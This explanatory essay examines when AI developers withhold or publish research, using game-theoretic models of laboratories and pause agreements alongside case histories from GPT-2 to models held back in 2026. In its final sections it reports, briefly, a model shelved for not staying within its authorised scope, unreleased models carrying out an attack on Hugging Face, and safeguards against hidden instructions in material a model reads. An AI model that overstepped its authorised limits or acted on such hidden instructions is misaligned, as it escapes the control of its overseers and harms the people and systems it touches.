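A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Waiting together is an equilibrium here, because a laboratory that switched to publishing would get 3 instead of 4. Publishing together is also an equilibrium, because a laboratory that switched to waiting would get 0 instead of 2. In a third equilibrium, each laboratory waits with probability two-thirds, but any small change in expectations upsets it.

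Which equilibrium the laboratories reach depends on how much they trust each other. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4*q* to A, and publishing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. A does better by waiting only if *q* is above two-thirds. So A may publish even though it prefers joint delay and thinks B will probably wait.

More laboratories make this harder. If five have the method, A needs to be two-thirds sure that all four of the others will wait. If their decisions are independent, A must be about 90% sure of each one. With eleven laboratories, A must be 96% sure of each.

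The penalty for coming second matters just as much. If a laboratory that waits alone gets 1.5 instead of 0, A should wait whenever *q* is above one-third. Hill and Stein's biology data suggest the real penalty may be mild, but researchers act on the penalty they expect, which was far larger in that survey. Correcting these expectations, or giving scooped authors a grace period, could lead some researchers to wait without a ban on publishing.

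Trust is not enough if each laboratory's best outcome is to publish alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which two companies are about to release software that will manage power grids. A company that rushes while its competitor finishes the safety work wins the market. Changing the 3s in the table to 5s gives the same kind of game, a prisoner's dilemma. A now does better by publishing whatever B does, and the only equilibrium is that both publish, even though both would prefer to wait together. To wait, they need an agreement with penalties. Academic groups competing for credit are probably closer to the first game, and companies competing for customers are probably closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

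Laboratories also choose when to publish. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two researchers who each make a breakthrough in private and decide how long to develop it before disclosing it. Suppose another month of work would make a paper 5% more valuable, but a rival might publish during that month and take all the credit. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 5%. The rival faces the same choice, so each has more reason to hurry if the other does. When the two researchers are similar, the model has only one equilibrium, so they cannot agree on a more patient one.

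Competition for credit can also lead researchers to publish a result in pieces. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) describes a model by Boyer in which researchers who might lose the race to a major finding publish intermediate results to secure some credit. In a related model by Heesen, sharing every partial result is the only equilibrium, provided the researchers are in similar positions. If AI research works this way, much of a dangerous method could be public before anyone has a complete version to review.

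### The unilateralist's curse

Laboratories could publish too much even if they cared only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can release something without the others' consent. Each member estimates the release's value to society and goes ahead only if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors but are not generally biased towards optimism. Even if most members correctly judge a release to be harmful and hold back, it still happens if one member mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

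Let *p* be the probability that one member misjudges a harmful result as safe. If the errors are independent, all *n* members judge it correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The result therefore gets out with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 5%, this is 23% with five members, 40% with ten, 64% with twenty and 92% with fifty. The problem gets worse as the result spreads, because *n* is the number of actors able to release it. When replication becomes cheap enough for universities as well as large companies, many more people have to judge correctly.

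One remedy is to take the decision away from individuals. The table compares several rules for twenty laboratories, each with a 5% chance of judging a harmful result safe and a 5% chance of judging a good result harmful. "Almost never" means less than once in a million cases.

| Rule | A harmful result gets out | A good result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may publish | 64% | Almost never |
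| At least two must favour publication | 26% | Almost never |
| One chosen laboratory decides | 5% | 5% |
| A majority must favour publication | Almost never | Almost never |
| All twenty must favour publication | Almost never | 64% |

Bostrom and colleagues point out that even an arbitrary rule of deference, such as letting the tallest person decide, removes the group's bias. Majority voting does better because it cancels out individual errors. Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member can block something good. An international agreement that needs every country's signature has the same weakness.

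The near-perfect score for majority voting assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all twenty laboratories rely on the same safety test, they all make the same errors, and the harmful result gets out 5% of the time under every rule in the table. Real laboratories share some evidence and methods, so both the curse and the benefit of voting are probably smaller than these figures suggest.

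The laboratories could instead share their data and reasoning before deciding. This might remove the disagreement, but some people disagree even after full discussion, and sometimes sharing the data is itself dangerous. Actors who can't talk to each other can still require a higher estimated value before publishing. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. A single actor should publish when its estimate is above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four.

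A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that fully rational actors would already allow for the unilateralist's curse. A researcher's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and if the others follow their own judgement, that happens only when they all think the result is harmful. Suppose three researchers are each right 75% of the time, and a result is equally likely to be good or harmful. If one thinks it is good and the other two think it is harmful, the chance that it is good is only 25%. A researcher who thinks the result is good should therefore stay silent.

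But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and no one can infer anything from the silence. Each researcher should then trust their own judgement again. In the post's equilibrium, researchers who think the result is good therefore publish only some of the time, or about 15% of the time if there are 15 researchers who are each right 75% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful result then gets out about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgement. A good result stays hidden about 18% of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2% of the time, so even rational actors do much better by consulting each other.

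Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that the historical record does not favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably opposed the leak. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because scholars deferred too much to authority. This is less true in modern science, they suggest, because researchers win prizes for being first.

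The argument for deference also depends on how common harmful results are. Suppose one result in 100 is harmful, and compare the first and third rules in the table. Over 100 results, letting one laboratory decide would keep about five good results hidden and prevent 0.59 harmful releases on average. That is worthwhile only if a harmful release does more than about eight times as much harm to society as hiding a good result. For most AI papers it clearly doesn't, so the argument applies to the few areas where a single release could do great damage.

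### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

The same paper may help both people who want to misuse a technology and people trying to stop them, so it can be hard to judge whether releasing it is harmful. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine which group gains more.

Publication adds little to the danger if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or from other attackers. It also adds little if they don't read or understand the paper, or lack the equipment and skills to apply it. Defensive research can also help attackers. For example, a published system for detecting fake text shows forgers what to avoid.

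The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those with enough skill to apply its findings but not enough to discover them, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. This range depends on what a laboratory releases. A new scientific insight can help even highly skilled groups, while code mostly helps less skilled ones, because a highly skilled group can rebuild the code from the paper. Model weights help groups that can't afford to train the model themselves.

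Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. If every laboratory assumes that the others will publish, all of them will publish, as in the worse equilibrium of the two-laboratory game. This is a sensible way to choose a rule for a field, but a single laboratory that can't influence the others may gain no security by withholding a result that will appear elsewhere next week.

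How much a paper helps defenders again depends on whether they already knew about the problem and can use the information. A paper that warns of an obvious attack adds little. A warning is worth more if it prompts additional people to work on a defence. It also helps only if a good defence exists and people can put it into practice, which varies greatly between fields.

| Published knowledge | Available defence | Putting it into practice |
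|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Easy, through automatic updates |
| A flaw in master-key locks | Giving up master keys | Slow and costly, one building at a time |
| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | Knowing how a centrifuge works doesn't help build a shelter |
| How to imitate a voice | Software that detects fakes, where it works | May require monitoring ordinary phone calls |

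Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Recognising people by their voices is too useful to give up, so there is no simple patch. Attackers can also train their models to evade detection software. Publication may also do little to help defenders, because some are large technology companies that would probably have discovered the method themselves.

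Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that their framework covers only security and leaves out the wider benefits of openness, such as economic growth, scientific progress, international cooperation and public oversight of laboratories. A paper could make misuse somewhat easier and still be well worth publishing. The framework also has no weights or units, so two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about the total.

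AI models can now find software flaws themselves, which weakens the contrast between AI misuse and software flaws that was reasonable in 2020. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory's decision about when to release such an AI model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers need only find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. If both sides get a better AI model at the same time, attackers still have fewer steps to complete. Landolt and colleagues find that defenders do best when they get the AI model first.

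Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need two weeks after a model's public release to build an exploit, defenders need four weeks with the model to ship a patch, and 10% of computers install the patch each week. If both sides get the model on the same day, every computer is vulnerable when the attacks begin. If defenders get it eight weeks earlier, the patch has been out for six weeks when the attacks begin and protects 60% of computers. In a real case, Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox flaws before the model's public release.

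The model has only one laboratory, so attackers can't get an equally good system elsewhere. It also assumes that defenders can see exactly how far the attackers have got. Landolt and colleagues estimated both sides' abilities by asking a panel of language models, so the optimal length of the head start is much less certain than the case for giving one. In practice, the head start ends when another developer releases a comparable system, so it matters how quickly followers catch up.

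### How long a leader that stops stays ahead

A leader that pauses can stay ahead for longer than the follower's lag suggests, even when diffusion speeds up the follower. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows this with a model in which the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month. Diffusion adds a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*, because the follower has more to learn from a leader that is further ahead.

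If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + *δG*).

Starting from a gap *G*₀, the solution is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*.

The follower catches up when *G*(*t*) = 0. Rearranging gives e^(*δT*) = 1 + *δG*₀/*a*, so the catch-up time is

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*).

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower slightly below it, with *G*₀ at about 0.058. With *δ* = 0.106 and *a* = 0.0014 per month, *T* is about 16 months. Without diffusion, the follower would need 0.058/0.0014, or about 41 months.

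The follower closes the first half of the gap in five months but takes eleven to close the second half. At the start, diffusion provides more than four-fifths of its progress. As it approaches the leader, it has less left to copy and has to rely on its own slow research. A follower that has kept pace with the leader may therefore depend heavily on the leader's continued progress.

The constant-speed formula overestimates the catch-up time because it leaves out growth in computing power. In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. The follower's research also becomes more productive as its models improve. With both effects included, the follower catches up after 12 months.

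| Change to the full model | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| The follower's research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| The follower's own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion is halved | 14.9 months |

Halving diffusion therefore gives a paused leader 2.9 more months. This doesn't show that secrecy is better than chip controls, because the changes in the table differ in size and Gan does not estimate their costs. In the constant-speed model, when catch-up takes twice as long as the lag, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months. Halving diffusion could also be very difficult, because *δ* combines every route by which results spread.

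Nobody has measured the six-month lag or the 12-month catch-up time. Both are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan chose *a* and *δ* to match them, which implies that diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Because the 81% follows from those judgements, it isn't evidence that diffusion dominates. In the constant-speed version, with catch-up still at 12 months, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94% and an eight-month lag 58%. The tests of released models give some support for the six-month lag, but they can't show how long catch-up takes after a leader stops, because the leading developers kept releasing better models throughout.

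If the follower advances mostly through its own research, a leader that pauses has much less time before the follower catches up. When Gan removes diffusion from the model and sets the follower's own research fast enough to stay six months behind, catch-up takes only six months. A government that overestimates how much its competitor depends on copying could therefore pause for too long.

A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. If it advances at a constant speed *v*, the gap approaches (*v* − *a*)/*δ*, and the follower never overtakes as long as *v* is at least *a*. In the full model, the leader could stay ahead by using 0.86% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But it would then be almost level with the follower and have practically no time to respond if the follower sped up.

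### How long an agreement to pause can last

Two countries could avoid this problem by pausing together. Gan models such an agreement as a prisoner's dilemma and uses the model to examine Plan A, a proposal for a five-year pause by the United States and China. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly races while the other pauses, the racing country gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country does better by racing.

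Inspections can change this if they reveal a secret advance before the other country loses its position. The other country then resumes development, and both get 1.0, as in a race. If the chance of timely detection is *d*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *d*) + 1.0*d* on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when *d* is about 32%.

The chance of timely detection depends on how much time the inspectors have. Gan assumes that they find a secret advance at an average rate of *m* per month, so they find it within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). For this probability to reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. Inspections reduce each country's payoff by 27*m*. Since cooperation yields a payoff 1.5 higher than a race, neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056, so *w* must be at least 6.9 months. With less time, inspections frequent enough to reach 32% would reduce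 each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

The inspectors have 12 months at the start of the pause, because the follower would need that long to catch up. But both countries keep adding compute while capability research is on hold, so a follower that broke the agreement later could advance faster, even though the gap between the countries had not changed. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. It drops below the necessary 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer supportable in the main example.

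| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never supportable |
| It takes two months to resume development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and no diffusion | Never supportable |

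These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, including how much each country values survival and control over AI. They also depend on the time available to catch a secret advance by the leader staying at 12 months. If that time shrinks as well, and a 12-month advance by the leader is decisive, the agreement lasts only until month 12.4.

The assumed danger of racing matters even more. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both countries race. In Gan's simulation of AI development, it is 80%, so high that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Inspections work only if the threat to respond is credible, which it isn't until safety research has reduced the danger, so the agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where racing carries a 28% risk, the benefits of cooperation are too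 small to justify inspections, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

A supportable agreement in this model is also far from secure. Inspections that make cheating unprofitable on average would still fail to catch a secret advance in time in 68% of cases. A government that can't accept that risk would need more inspections, which would shorten the agreement. Even when inspections are affordable, the countries may not trust each other enough to pause, because racing together remains an equilibrium.

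In every variant, the time to respond shrinks as compute grows, even if the visible gap stays the same. In the equations, the shrinking would stop if both countries also froze their stock of chips, but Gan takes compute growth as given and does not estimate what such a freeze would cost.

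## What happened when AI developers withheld results

Some AI developers have held back results without any promise that their rivals would do the same. In a few of these cases, the records are good enough to show who got around the restriction and how soon.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. It published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns about malicious uses and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. At first OpenAI gave no date for releasing the rest. In May it switched to a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while outside researchers studied the full model.

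| 2019 | Version OpenAI released | Developments elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters, 8% of full size | |
| May | 355 million, 23% | Two other teams withhold their own largest models |
| June | | A student in Munich announces a full-size copy |
| August | 774 million, 50% | Two students at Brown University release a full-size copy; Nvidia trains a model five times larger |
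| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Larger models are already public |

The student in Munich was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate who had never worked with Transformers or with Google's AI chips. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimates that he spent about 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May. The project cost him only €600–800 because a Google research programme lent him the chips for free. He said he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

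Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his copy was far worse. On one standard test, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and the copy had 109.5, where a lower score means the model predicts text better. In his *Addendum*, Leahy puts this down to differences in the training setup, since he didn't have all the details of OpenAI's. He thought the copy was probably less dangerous than even the smallest version OpenAI had released. He also believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them. But after discussing the risks with other people, he stopped work and kept the model private, partly because someone could have used it as a shortcut to a better one.

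By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size version. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. Some of the restraint was deliberate, since Hugging Face and the developers of Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, adopted similar staged releases.

The restraint ended that same month, when the two Brown students published their copy. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues stress in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had any experience with language models. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. Much of the code and many of the settings came from Grover. Grover's developers had withheld their largest model, but the work they published made GPT-2 easier to copy.

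The students built a substitute for OpenAI's dataset from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. Their dataset, OpenWebText, stayed in use longer than the model. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), Gokaslan believes it became an industry standard because OpenAI never released the original.

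Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing. They argued that so many people could replicate GPT-2 that withholding one more copy would achieve little, and that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. The first reason is only partly right, because the several groups that could build the model had all kept it private until then. The students' release made it available to people who didn't have $50,000 or a Google grant to build their own.

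People who wanted to download GPT-2 in February had to wait about six months, until they could get it elsewhere. Under OpenAI's schedule they would have waited almost nine, so in the last stage OpenAI was withholding something they could already get. It completed the schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field an example of a full staged release.

### What OpenAI learned in those months

Developers stage a release to learn from each version before publishing the next. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI counted the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. A centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute found that it could retrain GPT-2 to write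 propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

No reliable defence emerged during those months. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 articles are machine-written, and the detector also correctly classifies 95% of the genuine ones. It would catch 950 fakes but wrongly flag 4,950 genuine articles, so about five out of six alarms would be false. OpenAI had earlier estimated that a useful detector would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. It still published the detector, acknowledging that this would help forgers evade it.

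OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, although it conceded that it couldn't know about every threat. The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very useful to criminals. We can't determine which from the lack of evidence before the full release, or from the testimony of people who had argued for or against the delay.

Opinions at the time were divided. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, who argued that withholding the model slowed research into countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not much use because GPT-2 was too easy to copy, but that the release set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly argued that the field would need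 examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that someone had to create them.

Clark looked back on the decision five years later. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, highlights Clark's comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By then, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. Compared with the Brown students' $50,000, the cost had fallen roughly fivefold every year, so a barrier based on cost alone would not have lasted long.

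### The argument over publication norms

Within a day of the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction to OpenAI's decision as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special, and others suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, objected to describing the withholding of GPT-2 as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the phrase comes from, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes it, waits for a patch and then publishes. No company could patch the problem with GPT-2, because the weakness lay in how people respond to convincing text. There was also no date for publication. EFF expected the danger to grow during the wait, because powerful organisations would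 reproduce the model while the public did not know what it could do.

EFF also worried that if safety became an acceptable excuse for secrecy, companies could use it to withhold results they simply wanted to keep. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep data and code private, and the expectation that researchers publish is one of the few pressures on them to share. Few outsiders can rebuild withheld results because the computing is so expensive. EFF therefore asked OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult people outside the company before deciding whether to withhold results.

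OpenAI later addressed part of this criticism when it gave four research organisations access to the full model and eventually released it to everyone. But OpenAI chose the partners and decided to release the model, which is the arrangement EFF objected to. The concern about large firms also applies more strongly to today's models, which two students could not retrain with borrowed chips.

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) trace most of the sharp disagreement between reasonable people to different beliefs about the risks, whether withholding works, and what the field will need later. These beliefs are separate, so someone might fear the misuse of GPT-2 and still oppose withholding it because others would copy it anyway. Someone else might think GPT-2 harmless but want laboratories to practise withholding on it before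 they build something more dangerous, which is close to Huyen's position.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also argue that a laboratory can vary what it releases, when, and to whom, rather than publishing everything or nothing. In many cases, researchers already left out some of the data, models or code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya want an established process for deciding on releases, so that a laboratory can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping its advances to itself. They also suggest assessing risks at the start of a project, although this is difficult for research into very general capabilities.

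The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include OpenAI, published six recommendations on the question in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to discuss them routinely. It asked lab heads to review those consequences earlier and to commend staff who identify harms. It also asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

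These recommendations are voluntary, so they can help laboratories that would wait if they trusted each other to wait too, but they help much less when a laboratory benefits from going first regardless of what the others do.

### The late papers on GPT-3 and Gopher

Two later delays attracted far less attention. Ben Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. He thinks both laboratories waited partly to understand or reduce the potential harms before other people had wide access to such models. He also thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly.

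A simple rule puts a ceiling on what a late paper can achieve. If a laboratory publishes *w* months late, and its rivals would have had the idea by themselves after *d* months, they start later by

min(*w*, *d*) months.

The GPT-3 paper could have come out in January 2020 but came out in May, so *w* is about four months. Cottier guesses that in May rivals were about six months from discovering the idea themselves, which makes *d* about ten months, counted from January. If he is right, the delay would have held rivals up for the full four months.

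But Cottier's guess assumes that OpenAI had also withheld its scaling laws. OpenAI published those in January 2020, at about the time the delay to the GPT-3 paper began. For four months, rivals could read why a much larger model should work but had not seen one. The scaling laws seem to have helped them less than one might expect, since nobody announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver did in 2021, a year after GPT-3. The demonstration that OpenAI withheld was probably more persuasive. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that GPT-3 gave DeepMind an organisational push to build a model on that scale.

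The nine-month delay in publishing Gopher probably gave DeepMind less of an advantage per month. Competitors already knew from GPT-3 that such models worked, so the Gopher paper mainly added to what they knew about training them.

Both estimates of how long withholding delayed followers remain guesses, as do such estimates for most withheld research. The delay is the time between when followers would have obtained a result if it had been published immediately and when they actually obtained it, and only the second date can be observed. GPT-2's weights are an exception, because a published file is available to everyone the same day. For a method, someone has to estimate how quickly followers would have understood it, paid for the computing and made it work.

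The date of the first result can be wrong, as it was during the year DeepMind kept Gopher private. Chips also usually get cheaper and related papers appear while a laboratory withholds a result, so a slow follower may have been held back by a lack of money rather than by the secrecy.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind described its AlphaFold 3 model in detail but withheld the code. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024, although the journal normally expects authors to share their code. DeepMind instead offered a free website, which allowed a small number of non-commercial predictions a day and could not handle most potential drugs.

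Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, told *Nature* that the company was trying to balance scientists' access against the commercial interests of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. *Nature*'s editors also mentioned biosecurity when they defended publishing the paper without the code.

More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter objecting that they could not properly test AlphaFold 3 or build on it. Within a week of publication, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It released the code on 11 November 2024 and let academics apply for the trained weights.

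Before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, other developers had built their own versions from the paper, which set out the algorithm step by step. The Chinese company Baidu released one in August and the American start-up Chai Discovery another in September, and both reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. Withholding the code therefore delayed well-staffed groups by three or four months at most. DeepMind's code remained closed to commercial users after its release, so drug companies had to be more careful about licences. But in the same month, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under a licence that allows commercial use.

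The protest probably brought DeepMind's own release forward, since DeepMind promised it so soon after publication. It's less clear whether the protest changed when scientists got a usable model, because Baidu and Chai Discovery would have had good reasons to build theirs anyway.

The terms of the release are also evidence about the motive. A ban on commercial use protects Isomorphic Labs from competing drug companies, but it does little against someone who wants to design a toxin, because such a person is unlikely to respect a licence. Requiring academics to apply for the weights makes more sense as a biosecurity measure, though it also helps DeepMind enforce the licence.

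### When laboratories closed for business reasons

OpenAI had built ChatGPT on Google's Transformer. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company would now share papers only after turning the findings into products. The policy, which The Washington Post reported that May, was meant to stop competitors from profiting from Google's research before Google did.

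OpenAI made a similar change in March 2023, when the "GPT-4 Technical Report" left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important later.

Google DeepMind's rules later became stricter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company held back generative AI papers it considered strategic for six months, and that researchers had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. A six-month delay helps a company protect its lead because outside developers in 2026 usually needed six to eight months to match a leading model. A paper published that late does little to help them catch up sooner.

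A publication review can also hide things that the public ought to know. A current DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that the company had blocked publication of work that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with competitors. This is one person's account, but it describes the danger that Whittlestone and Ovadya had in mind. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company blocked a paper because it would help attackers or because it was embarrassing.

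A developer's stated reasons for withholding results are weak evidence of its motive, so it helps to look at whom the restriction keeps out. A safety restriction should exclude people who might do harm, even if they would pay, and admit independent researchers, even if they might criticise the developer. A commercial restriction does the reverse. By this test, GPT-2's staged release looks mostly like a safety measure, since OpenAI gave outside researchers the model and was not selling it. Google's 2023 policy looks commercial. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's methods is harder to classify, because it hinders reckless developers as much as careful ones.

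Another clue is whether the developer gives up revenue. This isn't conclusive either, since a company may delay a faulty product to protect its reputation. But a company that cites safety as the reason for hiding its method, while still selling access to the model, gives up very little revenue.

### Models held back in 2026

The dangers of the models that developers restricted in 2026 were much better documented than those of GPT-2. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example, beat every generally available model in CAISI's attack-writing test. Anthropic introduced it in April without a general release and let defenders such as Mozilla use it first.

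EFF's objection to the analogy with software flaws is much weaker here because Mozilla can patch its own program. Delay can therefore provide protection that it could not provide against fake news.

How much time Anthropic gained depends on its competitors. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month. It scored lower on CAISI's test, but it made part of the capability commercially available almost immediately. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber skills, which suggests they would match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. This projection is rough because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

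Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Argon but for a much shorter time. When it announced the model on 30 September, it gave access to a small group. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, the group consisted of trusted cyber defenders, who were to receive a version without the usual restrictions on cyber tasks. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for examining models before release. It wanted to strengthen safeguards against misuse and hidden instructions in the material the model reads, improve monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and secure the isolated environments in which the model runs.

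Thirteen days later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, though free users still had to wait. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google had always planned to start the wider release with paying customers, so price as well as safety determined who got the model.

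Thirteen days is enough to test safeguards and fix some faults, but it gives defenders little time to patch widely used software. Argon also wasn't far ahead of other models. It tied at 68% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 on a test of repairing security flaws. That test measures defence, so Argon could still have been better at attacks. But the tie suggests the restriction did more to give Google time to prepare its own product than to keep a unique capability out of circulation.

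OpenAI gave up more with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company still had GPT-6.1 Sol to sell, which *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) lists among the new models of that same week. Even so, shelving the larger model must have cost OpenAI some revenue, which makes a safety motive easier to believe.

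OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared what other people would do with the model, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because it could not rely on the model to obey. Withholding a release does less to address the second problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) points out that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

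### Publishing what a model produces

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Releasing the manuscripts but not the model lets mathematicians use the results. Competitors learn that such a model is possible and get some training material, with almost as many manuscripts as the 817 examples used to train LIMO. But LIMO's examples showed the reasoning step by step, whereas a finished manuscript usually leaves out the failed attempts and the search that led to the proof. A competitor would probably learn less from each manuscript than from a LIMO example, and could not use the model to generate more.

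OpenAI's motive is again hard to isolate. Publishing the manuscripts advertises the company's abilities and keeping the model private protects its lead, so doing both would make commercial sense even if the model were perfectly safe.

Some people inside the laboratories want to make this arrangement permanent. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some staff thought that future leading models should stay inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

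Business Today describes a middle option in which the companies would sell access only through particular applications for business, science and mathematics. Customers would see a narrower range of outputs than a general chatbot gives, which would make distillation harder.

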